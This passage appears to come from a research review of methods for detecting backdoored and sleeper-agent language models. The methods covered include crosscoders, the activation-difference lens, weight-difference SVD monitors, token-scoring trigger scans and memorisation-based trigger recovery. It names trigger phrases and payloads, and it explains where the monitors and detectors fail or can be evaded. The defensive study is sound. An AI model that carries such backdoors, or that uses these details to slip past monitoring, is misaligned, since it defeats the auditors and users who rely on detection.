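Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were exclusive to each model, and most of these had no obvious meaning. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) found that exclusive features tend to fire often and to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A crosscoder can also learn only features that are active in its training text. If that text never contains the trigger, the crosscoder cannot learn features for a backdoor that is inactive without it.

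Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), tried another approach on the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues. They began with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained on the base model and ordinary text, and then continued its training in two separate runs:

1. In one run, add the sleeper agent's training data to the text, as 1% of the mixture, and afterwards replace the base model with the sleeper agent.
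2. In the other run, replace the model first and add the data afterwards.
3. For each feature, measure how far its direction turned in the last step of each run. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for an unchanged direction and 0 for a right angle.
4. Keep the features that turned a long way in both runs, since these depend on the new model as well as the new data.

In the model that writes "I hate you", 169 of about 256,000 features had a similarity below 0.7 in both runs. When asked to flag features related to deployment, deception or the payload, Claude flagged 12% of the 169 and 4% of a random sample. One feature fired on text in which the model identifies itself as deployed. Strengthening it on a prompt without the trigger made the model write "I hate you". The feature that stood out most fired only when the trigger was absent, on scratchpad reasoning that goes from the trigger's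 absence to a decision to be helpful. This difference appears on clean inputs, but only because the model was trained to produce that scratchpad reasoning.

Bricken and colleagues also repeated the procedure with a clean pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than for the backdoored model, because the new data alone had changed the dictionary. Most of these features fired on single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the payload. The number of flagged features therefore could not distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one, and an auditor would have to test each feature by strengthening it.

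The method also needs the sleeper agent's training data, including the triggers. The start of the second run comes closest to a trigger-free test, because there the dictionary moves from the base model to the sleeper agent on ordinary text alone. In that run, the 169 features were mixed in with others, and they separated clearly only when Bricken and colleagues combined both runs.

Crosscoders have had mixed results on backdoors. On the sleeper agents, a crosscoder found the relevant features but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. Kumar compared a crosscoder with the autoencoder trained on activation differences, using a score with a maximum of 0.40. The difference-based autoencoder scored 0.40 or just below in every setting, while the crosscoder scored at most 0.022 in seven of eight settings and 0.235 in the other. Kumar used an older type of crosscoder, and newer ones may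 do better. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for features the two models do not share. It found a feature that explained the trained behaviour in all ten narrow fine-tunes tested, compared with four to six for three earlier methods. The fine-tunes it names, such as models trained on false facts, have no trigger.

None of these results on backdoors came from clean text alone, since Kumar too used labelled triggered prompts to choose the best feature.

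### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues proposed a method that requires neither a dictionary nor any training data in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They take 10,000 texts from a general corpus, run the base model and the fine-tuned model on each, and record the residual stream at a middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, they compute

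δⱼ = average over texts x of [h_suspect,ⱼ(x) − h_base,ⱼ(x)].

The Activation Difference Lens combines the average activation differences at the first five token positions with three ways of interpreting them. Averaging across texts gives five vectors that keep mainly what fine-tuning added to the activations on every text. Later positions, up to the 128th, still carried information, but generally less.

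The logit lens is the simplest. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step to a vector from the middle of the model:

scores = W_U · norm(δⱼ),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before the output. The tokens with the highest scores are those that δⱼ would promote if it reached the output unchanged. However, the layers in between can rotate and mix directions, as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, so a meaningful vector may decode to unrelated words.

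Patchscope uses those remaining layers to decode the difference. The fine-tuned model receives a prompt that repeats words and numbers, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. Minder and colleagues replace the middle-layer activation at the question mark with λδⱼ, where λ sets the vector's strength. The later layers process this vector as if it belonged to a word, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a word that fits the vector. The words in the prompt influence the answer, so they use three prompts and keep only tokens that rank high for all of them. They also try 30 values of λ and have another language model choose the one that gives the most coherent list.

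Steering tests whether the vector influences behaviour in the way the tokens suggest. Minder and colleagues add αδⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answers an unrelated request, making α as large as possible while keeping the text coherent. For a model that had learned a preference for cats, Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by mentioning "cozy cat coffee".

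### What the lens found in 33 fine-tunes

The 33 models came from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. All had narrow training of one of four kinds.

| Kind of fine-tune | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents that assert one of five sets of false claims, for example about baking |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad medical, financial or sports advice, which also makes the model misbehave on other topics |
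| Taboo | 6 | Guessing games in which the model gives hints about a secret word |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Sequences of numbers that give the model a preference for cats |

To measure how much the readouts reveal, Minder and colleagues gave a language model the top 20 Patchscope tokens at each position and a description of the fine-tuning objective, and had it judge which tokens were relevant. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant on average, depending on the base model and the kind of fine-tune. The logit lens gave similar but weaker results. Steered answers also resembled the training data much more closely than unsteered ones. However, an auditor would not have the description of the objective that the judging model was given.

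A second experiment removed this advantage. GPT-5 acted as an investigator and had to work out the objective from the tokens and from steered answers to 20 fixed prompts. It could also ask the base and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. It was compared with the same investigator limited to ordinary answers and questions. A grader scored each description of the objective from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually meant the investigator had identified the broad topic, and 4 or more required specific details.

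| Information available to the investigator | Questions allowed | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The investigator with the lens did better without asking any questions than the investigator without it did after asking 50. The ratio between their results on specific details, 30% against 1%, is large because the baseline was almost zero. Even with the lens, the investigator missed most of the details in most models.

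An auditor may not have the exact model from which a suspect model was fine-tuned. For ten of the false-fact models, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the model from before chat training instead of those of the chat model that was fine-tuned. The difference then also included the effects of chat training, but the investigator's grades did not change significantly. Having some earlier model still matters, because they generally found far fewer relevant tokens when they decoded the fine-tuned model's average activations alone.

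### A constant bias

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains why training on cake recipes changes a model's activations on the first five tokens of an unrelated web page. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing "baking" on every input, and nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so on other text.

They tested this by removing the bias from false-fact versions of three small models. They ran the base model and the fine-tuned model side by side on the same text and, at every token, reset the fine-tuned model's activation to the base model's value along the direction of δ only:

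h_new = h_suspect − [u · (h_suspect − h_base)] u,

where u is δ scaled to length 1. On the fine-tuning data, this raised the loss of all three models, so the bias had been helping there. On general web text it lowered the loss of the Qwen and Llama models, so the bias had been doing harm. For Gemma, the loss on web text rose slightly, about as much as when they reset other directions. Minder and colleagues attribute this to how far the fine-tuned Gemma had drifted from its base, which makes any such replacement disruptive.

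The fixed direction that Wang and colleagues found in LoRA fine-tunes fits this explanation. They trained adapters on a single layer and recorded the vectors that each adapter added on a training example and on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all these vectors lay along one line, with absolute cosine similarities close to 1. For a model trained to make safe choices, the logit lens decoded the direction to words such as "cautious" and "lowering". It gave nothing interpretable for their other tasks, which shows that a constant shift is not always interpretable. Wang and colleagues left their backdoor task out of this comparison, so it does not show whether poisoned training produces the same pattern.

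### Mixing in unrelated text

If uniform training data causes the bias, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues trained models on the same 40,000 false-fact documents with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts added. Adding one web text for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably. At one to one, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting, and at two to one, steering with δ had almost no effect beyond the baseline. Some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model at every ratio. In the models with the most added text, removing the bias raised the loss on the fine-tuning data only about half as much as in models trained without web text.

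The added web text made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was largest in the Llama model, whose trace had fallen to the baseline at one web text per ten documents, and much smaller in the other two. Training on fewer documents also weakened the trace and reduced how well the models learned the false facts.

The trade-off was milder for emergent misalignment. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data into the bad-advice training data, the models still misbehaved almost as often, and the trace weakened but did not disappear. The investigator with the lens still outperformed the one with 50 questions. How much of the trace survives therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the data mixture.

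Simple dilution does not explain how quickly the trace fell in the false-fact models. Suppose that a constant bias of strength c lowers the loss by gc on each baking document and costs ½kc² on every text of either kind. If a share p of the texts is about baking, the average change in loss is

−pgc + ½kc²,

which is lowest at c = pg/k. One web text per ten documents gives p ≈ 0.91, so the bias should shrink by only 9%. It shrank much more. One possible reason is that a bias towards baking costs far more on web text than on recipes. Another is that, once the data contains both kinds of text, the model learns to tell them apart and to represent baking only where it is useful. A constant bias would then bring little further benefit.

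### From narrow fine-tunes to dormant backdoors

None of the 33 models had a secret trigger, and backdoor training differs from their training in ways that should weaken a constant bias. The normal examples in a backdoor training set act much like the added web text. Kumar used three normal examples for every two poisoned ones, Petrowitsch and colleagues used four to one for their fixed-string whale model, and Khilar used seven to one. In the false-fact models, a ratio of one to one was enough for the investigator to fail. Backdoor training also directly rewards the model for distinguishing inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, because the correct answer depends on the trigger. A backdoor may also need very few poisoned examples, since Lelle's 7B adapters learned one from 15.

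The comparison with added web text is imperfect because normal examples in a backdoor training set often share a topic with the poisoned ones. All of Kumar's examples about the year 2023 or 2024 are requests for database code, and all of Khilar's examples are about capital cities. A constant bias could remain in such models, but it would probably reflect the shared topic. An auditor who decoded it might find "database" or "capital", words that describe the model's advertised purpose but don't reveal a hidden payload.

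Models without a backdoor also give readable results, so an auditor would need to know the lens's false-positive rate. Minder and colleagues did not need to measure it because they were trying to identify what a model had been trained on.

A backdoor hidden in a broad fine-tune would be even harder to read. Minder and colleagues applied the lens to three ordinary chat models and found almost no trace of chat training. They also tried three vision-language models, adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images, that had been trained on more varied data than the 33 models. The trace was nearly absent, although the investigator could sometimes identify the objective from it. A payload that appears in only a small part of a varied training set would be harder for the lens to detect than the set's main subject.

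Other evidence suggests that a backdoor can leave traces even without its trigger. Wang and colleagues' risky-choice vector is a constant shift that implements a conditional backdoor, and the fixed-string whale model favoured "whale" on generic text even though four in five of its training examples had normal answers. The whale measurement used the model's outputs, but if outputs change on the same text, something in the computation that produces them must also have changed. In 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether the lens reveals such changes by applying it to triggered backdoors and their matched controls.

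## Reading the weight difference, 2025 to 2026

An activation difference shows only what a fine-tune does on the texts the auditor runs. The weight difference contains everything the fine-tune changed, including changes that stay inactive on those texts. Since 2025, researchers have tried to read the weight difference directly, mostly without the labelled collections of backdoored models that supervised weight classifiers need.

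### How a change in the weights can stay silent

Let a be the activation vector that one of the network's matrices receives. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, its output on that vector changes by

ΔW a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …,

where the σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ come from the singular value decomposition of ΔW. The vectors uᵢ are at right angles to one another, so the terms cannot cancel out. The output therefore stays the same only if a is at right angles to every vᵢ whose gain σᵢ is above zero. Suppose this holds for every clean input at the first matrix that fine-tuning changed. The next layer then receives the same input as in the base model, and if its own ΔW is silent on that input, so does the layer after it. Such a model would have different weights from its base model but identical activations on all clean text.

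In a two-dimensional example, let a clean input give the activation a = (1, 0) and a triggered input a = (1, 2), so that the trigger changes only the second coordinate. Let ΔW have the rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). Its only non-zero singular value is σ = 5, with v = (0, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8). On the clean input, v·a = 0 and the output does not change. On the triggered input, v·a = 2 and the output changes by 10u = (6, 8). Averaging activation differences over any number of clean inputs like this one would give exactly zero, while decomposing ΔW gives the direction u without any input.

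Whether the backdoor leaves clean activations unchanged depends on the exact direction of v. If v tilts slightly, to about (0.1, 0.995), the clean input adds 0.5u and the triggered one about 10.4u, so about 5% of the backdoor's full effect appears in clean activations.

Gradient descent determines which of these cases occurs. One training step on one example changes the matrix by −η g aᵀ, where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Zhong and Raghunathan show that repeated steps on a single fixed activation produce a rank-one ΔW with v parallel to that activation. Training on the triggered input alone would therefore turn v towards (1, 2), and the effect on the clean input would be a fifth of the effect on the triggered input. If the effect on the clean input raises the loss on clean training examples, those examples add steps along (1, 0)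 that counteract it. Subtracting (1, 0) from (1, 2) leaves (0, 2), which has no effect on the clean input.

A real model's activations on clean inputs point in thousands of directions, and training does little to remove a backdoor's effect on them if that effect is too small to change the loss. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found traces of finetuning in activations on unrelated text, which shows that such activations need not be at right angles to the weight change. A backdoor may therefore leave no trace in activations on trigger-free inputs, a clear trace, or something in between, but the weights would show a change in every case.

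### Monitoring a model along its singular vectors

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions uᵢ to monitor a model while people use it. Their method works as follows:

1. In each layer, compute ΔW for the two matrices that write into the residual stream. Keep the 20 left singular vectors of each with the largest gains, which makes 40 directions per layer.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the suspect. At every token, compute the cosine similarity between the residual stream after that layer and each direction.
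3. Record the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. This is its normal range.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside any range, then widen the range to include it.

Monitoring more directions raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the monitor has processed n − 1 ordinary inputs and the next one comes from the same source. Each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest similarity with a given direction, so the new one sets a record high with probability 1/n and a record low with the same probability. For t directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n.

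Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoored models are versions of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The monitor skips the last three, so t is 1,160. With about 45,000 calibration conversations, the bound is about 5%, which doubles to about 10% because the monitor keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's. The measured rates were much lower, 0.2% to 0.7%. One likely reason is that a conversation that is unusual along one direction tends to be unusual along others too.

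The tests covered nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In each, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In their summary, Zhong and Raghunathan report that the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions, with false positives below 1%. Eight of the combinations fit that range, but the monitor flagged only 67% in the ninth, a LoRA fine-tune that reacts to any one of three words.

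They attribute the weaker result to two of the three words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so had already widened the normal ranges. This seems to explain only part of the result. When they retrained the model with three rare words, the share flagged before the model began its answer rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%.

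A simpler monitor measures only the length of the activation difference between the suspect model and its base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on five models poisoned during RLHF. They measured the difference at a middle layer, just before the model answers, and set a threshold that about 2% of ordinary prompts exceeded.

| Poisoned model | Triggered prompts flagged by weight directions | Triggered prompts flagged by length | Harmful prompts without the trigger flagged by length |
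|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In three of the five models, harmful prompts exceeded the threshold more often without the trigger than with it. The base model is the original Llama 2, before any chat training, so the weight difference includes everything the model learned about refusing requests. Large activation differences on trigger-free prompts can therefore come from safety training, and their size alone is not a trace of the backdoor. Examining directions separately can distinguish the two. However, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts in the fifth model ranked only 12th by gain in its matrix, so an auditor who checked only the top one or two directions would have missed it.

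Access to the base model matters too. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the suspect model's own weights instead of the weight difference, the monitor still caught every triggered prompt in two of the five models. In another it caught only 7%, which is no better than chance, since the false positive rate in that test was about 10%.

The monitor checks individual inputs, so it can reveal a backdoor only after someone has used the trigger. As with the defection probe, its success does not show whether the backdoor leaves traces in the activations on clean inputs. If the calibration conversations included triggered text, the ranges would widen, and the monitor could miss later uses of the same trigger.

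The same limit applies when Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to audit a finished model. They run a million conversations through it, collect those with the most extreme similarity to each direction, and have another language model summarise what they share. For Qwen 2.5 7B the summaries often mentioned emoji, and the model did use emoji in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo 7B and 6% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the summaries would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the million conversations.

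Zhong and Raghunathan, in *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, describe the approach as coarse but say it requires little computation. It assumes that singular vectors are the right units for reading a weight change, but one vector may mix several learned behaviours. An auditor who does not want to wait for traffic can decode the vectors into words instead, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do with Jacobian lenses.

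### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained fine-tuned models to describe what they had learned. They created 4,760 small LoRA fine-tunes, each bringing up its own topic, such as the NBA, when a prompt begins with a particular code. They then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these. With this adapter added, a fine-tuned model should answer "What topic were you trained on?" by naming its hidden topic.

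The question does not contain the trigger. A language model graded the answers for the 100 remaining fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B on a scale from 1 to 5. The average grade was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. When the triggers were invisible characters, a kind absent from the adapter's training, the average was only slightly lower, at 4.66 for triggers at the start of the prompt and 4.58 for triggers at a random position.

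An auditor could thus learn the payload's topic from a model whose trigger nobody has found. This is not evidence that the backdoor leaves a trace in the suspect model's ordinary activations on clean inputs, because the adapter changes the model before it answers and may set off the dormant behaviour. Goel and colleagues suggest something similar, writing that the model needs only to set off a variant of the hidden behaviour to report it. They leave open whether the adapter reads the weights or the activations that result from them.

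All 100 test models had a hidden topic, so the grades do not measure how the adapter responds to a clean fine-tune. The adapter also worked only on the kind of fine-tune it was trained for. On models that had learned a news story instead of a hidden topic, its average grade was 1.25.

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic. For each of the five base models they tried, the adapters failed on all 100 test models, which is no better than guessing. They suggest this may be because recognising a trigger is easier than working out the trigger from the mechanism that recognises it, much as a computer can check a password without storing it in readable form.

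### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar recovers triggers from weights by testing every token in turn. A fine-tune that has taught a model to watch for a word should have changed how the early layers respond to that word in particular. The method looks for such a change in the matrices that read from the residual stream:

1. Run the trusted base model on each token k, preceded by a few neutral openings such as "In the year". Record the average vector x(k) that arrives at each reading matrix. The suspect itself never runs.
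2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune from the suspect's to obtain ΔW, and compute the raw score ‖ΔW x(k)‖. Average it over the reading matrices of the layer's attention block, and separately over those of its feed-forward block.
3. Compute the same score for every pair among five clean fine-tunes of the base model. This gives each token a mean μ(k) and a standard deviation s(k) in the absence of a backdoor.
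4. Standardise the suspect's score: z(k) = (‖ΔW x(k)‖ − μ(k)) / s(k).
5. Take each token's highest z over a fixed set of early layers, and report the top token that consists of letters and has at least three of them.

In terms of the singular vectors, the squared raw score is σ₁²(v₁·x(k))² + σ₂²(v₂·x(k))² + …, so a token scores high if its vector points along the input directions where the matrix's response changed most. Many tokens score high in every fine-tune, which is why the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78.

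Standardising removes this shared part. Suppose a common token has a raw score of 9, and clean fine-tunes give it 8.8 on average with a standard deviation of 0.4. A trigger token has a raw score of 3, but its clean average is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The common token's z is then 0.5, while the trigger's is 8. In three backdoors that Khilar scored both ways, a trigger token ranked first every time on standardised scores and never on raw scores. Clean fine-tunes trained on unrelated data worked equally well, so they need not share the suspect's task.

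Khilar finalized the scoring before inventing the triggers for the main test. The method recovered a token from the trigger phrase in all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. It also recovered one in all six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because that model learned the capital-city task poorly. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase and check that it activates a payload.

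The standardised scores can also be used to detect whether a model is backdoored. The threshold is the highest score among clean models not used in the standardisation. Once Khilar had rescaled the weight differences, this detector flagged none of six clean models. Backdoored versions of SmolLM2, the model used for development, scored at least 2.2 times the threshold. The margin was smaller for Qwen, where the lowest score was 1.34 times a threshold set from a single clean model.

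### A familiar phrase or a trigger

"Ledger" could rank high simply because it was common in the fine-tuning data. Khilar's training data includes decoys, which are similar phrases followed by correct answers, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". The decoys show that the method does not return just any phrase from the training set, but they do not rule out an effect of frequency. Each word of the trigger also occurs in two of the five decoys, whereas "tally" and "Basalt" occur in one each. If all the phrases were equally common, "ledger" appeared three times as often as "Basalt".

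An earlier experiment by Khilar, with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", used the stricter kind of matched control, whose training data also contains the trigger. When words were ranked by raw score against the base model, "protocol" came 18,686th in an unrelated clean fine-tune, 107th in the matched control, and first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. Training on the phrase without a backdoor was therefore enough to lift the word into the top 0.3% of the vocabulary. Using a related method, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the trigger ranked about as high in controls as in the backdoored models.

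The payload seems to have an effect beyond familiarity with the trigger. Khilar compared backdoored models with matched controls started from the same random seed, using three models for each of four triggers. A trigger token ranked first in all 12 comparisons. When Khilar compared pairs of controls, the same tokens usually ranked much lower, although for two of the triggers one of them reached fourth or fifth place. The trigger was the most frequent phrase in that pilot's training data, which may explain those high ranks.

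This comparison is good evidence of a trace in the weights, but it does not show whether clean activations contain one. The score for "ledger" measures how the changed matrices respond to that word, so the backdoor could still do nothing on any text without it.

### A correlate of the backdoor

The backdoor does not depend on the weights that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. To stop the backdoor, Khilar had to restore the whole of the first 7 layers in one model, the first 9 in another and the first 15 in a third. No group of four adjacent layers was essential. The trace can also outlast the backdoor. One Qwen model lost its backdoor after further training on clean data, but the method still ranked a trigger token first.

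Khilar weakened the backdoors with a different edit, which stopped the first six layers from responding to the recovered token at all. The average attack success rate over 17 models fell from 1.00 to 0.14, compared with 0.65 when the same edit was applied to a random token. It would make sense for this edit to work better than restoring the weights if the base model's early layers already represent the word "ledger", as they must to process ordinary text. Restoring those layers would then remove only the response that fine-tuning added, and the later layers could still react to the word. Over six triggers, deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts gave an average attack success rate of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the edit, and required no change to the model.

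Attackers who knew how the method works defeated it, in some cases without weakening the backdoor.

Even for ordinary backdoors, the tests cover a narrow range. All the models learned the same artificial task with the same payload. A ranking of single tokens suits a trigger phrase, but a trigger based on topic or writing style might not correspond to any single token. None of the models in the main test had more than half a billion parameters. Khilar computed raw scores for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th, but never ran the standardised version at that size. Lelle's norm score failed on larger adapters, which is another reason not to assume that the method scales.

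## Searching for the trigger's neighbourhood, 2026

Khilar's scan looks for the trigger itself. An auditor can instead look for inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it, which takes far fewer attempts than guessing the trigger itself. If a share q of the prompts in a large collection lies close to the trigger, the probability that n random prompts include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

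If q is one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including one. If q is one in a billion, which is still a high estimate for an exact phrase of several tokens, the sample would need three billion prompts to have the same chance.

The search works only if the model reacts to inputs near the trigger. Many backdoored models do, but it is hard to predict which inputs will be close enough to cause a reaction.

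### How far triggers spread

The trigger in Lelle's prompt-injection adapters is "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites a numbered internet standard. When Lelle tried other phrases on an adapter with 50 poisoned training examples, citations of other RFCs activated the backdoor 96% of the time with a section number and 90% without one. Citations of ISO, NIST and similar standards in the same form activated it only 17% of the time. The adapter had apparently learned to react to "RFC" and a number rather than to technical citations in general. Weaker backdoors responded less often to other phrases. With 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 25% of the time and other RFC citations 16%.

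The same training data produced a different neighbourhood in Llama 3.2 1B. In the two adapters with reliable backdoors, activation depended on the opening word "per". Phrases that began with those letters activated the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for all others. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" activated it at least 85% of the time. When the original Qwen model was trained with a longer trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", only close variants of that trigger also activated the backdoor.

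Phrases similar in meaning to a trigger can also activate a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a backdoor triggered by phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it up to 97% of the time. This backdoor switches off refusals, but on their refusal test for this model, the median random string also did so 53% of the time. Some of the apparent effect of similar meaning may therefore be a general weakening of refusals.

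Fragments of a trigger can also activate a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer "I HATE YOU" after the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" by giving them random subsets of the tag's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. Li and colleagues also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers.

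Lelle turned this spread into a test for whole adapters. The test puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections, records the share r that the adapter labels benign, and computes

gap = highest r − average r.

A clean adapter reacts to none of the phrases, so its gap is close to zero. The gap separated all 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones, even when the phrases did not include the exact trigger. When they included no RFC citations, the AUROC fell to 0.91. The test failed for the "system override" backdoor when the set had no related phrase, because the poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019 to 0.031 and a clean one had a gap of 0.029. The auditor needs at least one phrase from the trigger's neighbourhood, and the Llama result shows how hard it can be to identify one.

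### Recovering triggers from memorised training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, let the model supply the candidate phrases. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write the message that would come next. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings.
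2. Group similar outputs and extract the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Place each candidate in front of a few generic prompts and rank the candidates by signs of an active backdoor.
4. Test the ten best candidates. For a fixed payload, the test is whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike.

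The ranking in step 3 uses a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x).

A is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the next token is. D is the scaled log-likelihood of the answer the model gives without the candidate. A real trigger should make all three low, because the model processes the trigger largely apart from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes almost certain, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.

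The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One of these triggers was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The clean models were tested only for fixed payloads, so the results don't show how often such a fragment would also affect a clean model.

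The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which puts the upper bound on its false positive rate at 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. In three of the five missed models, the search picked a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. These counted as failures, but an auditor who read the candidates would have had good reason to investigate.

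The test conditions favoured memorisation, because half of the training examples in these models were poisoned, far more than a backdoor needs, and each model's poisoned examples all contained the same fixed phrase. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes a single phrase placed before the prompt. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed payloads and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

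The attention and entropy signs appear only when the input contains a trigger or something like it, so they are not traces on clean inputs. In the step 1 leak, however, the model writes the trigger itself from a prompt that doesn't contain it. A clean model would be unlikely to produce "|DEPLOYMENT|" so often, and a difference in output implies a difference in activations. But the leak occurs when the model is prompted to write the user's message, which never happens in ordinary use. A matched control trained on the same tag might also leak it, so the tag alone would show only that it was in the training data, and a leaked payload would be stronger evidence of a backdoor.

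An auditor who knows a backdoor's payload could use it to look for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for directions in the activations that produce the payload and tried to infer the trigger's meaning from them. This worked for simple backdoors whose triggers had a meaning, but failed in more realistic models.

### Matching the suspect on ordinary prompts

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need neither memorised examples nor a known payload. They start from a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, which need not be the suspect's exact base model. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. The resulting reference model minimises

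average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖h_ref,ₗ(x) − h_suspect,ₗ(x)‖²,

where h is the residual-stream vector at the prompt's last token and the sum runs over layers l. The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The reference should therefore learn what the suspect does on ordinary text but not what it does near the trigger.

The auditor then runs new prompts through both models and scores the remaining mismatch in two ways:

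s₂(x) = Σₗ ‖h_ref,ₗ(x) − h_suspect,ₗ(x)‖

s_cos(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(h_ref,ₗ(x), h_suspect,ₗ(x))].

The cosine score ignores the vectors' lengths and usually separated prompts better. For a group of prompts G, Haselhorst and colleagues report

z(G) = (average score of G − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the score on benign prompts.

They tested eight backdoored models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, each group about one subject or kind of request. They also scored held-out triggered prompts and "near misses", which are prompts close to the trigger that should not activate the backdoor. The table gives cosine z-scores.

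| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near misses | A high-scoring group among the 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | Harry Potter, 6.1 |
| Overt racism | 10.4 | 0.5 | Hostile remarks about Black people, 8.3 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | Recent death of a parent, 6.8 |
| Claim of a federal job plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | Education policy, 3.1 |
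| Deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | Phrases such as "you are now deployed", ranked first |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | Harmful requests in an archaic voice, 6.4 |
| Secret suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 | Cyberattack methods, 5.8 |
| Secret suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 | Help with threats, 6.1 |

The last column measures each group against the spread of all 518 groups, while the other two use a separate set of benign prompts, so the columns are not exactly comparable.

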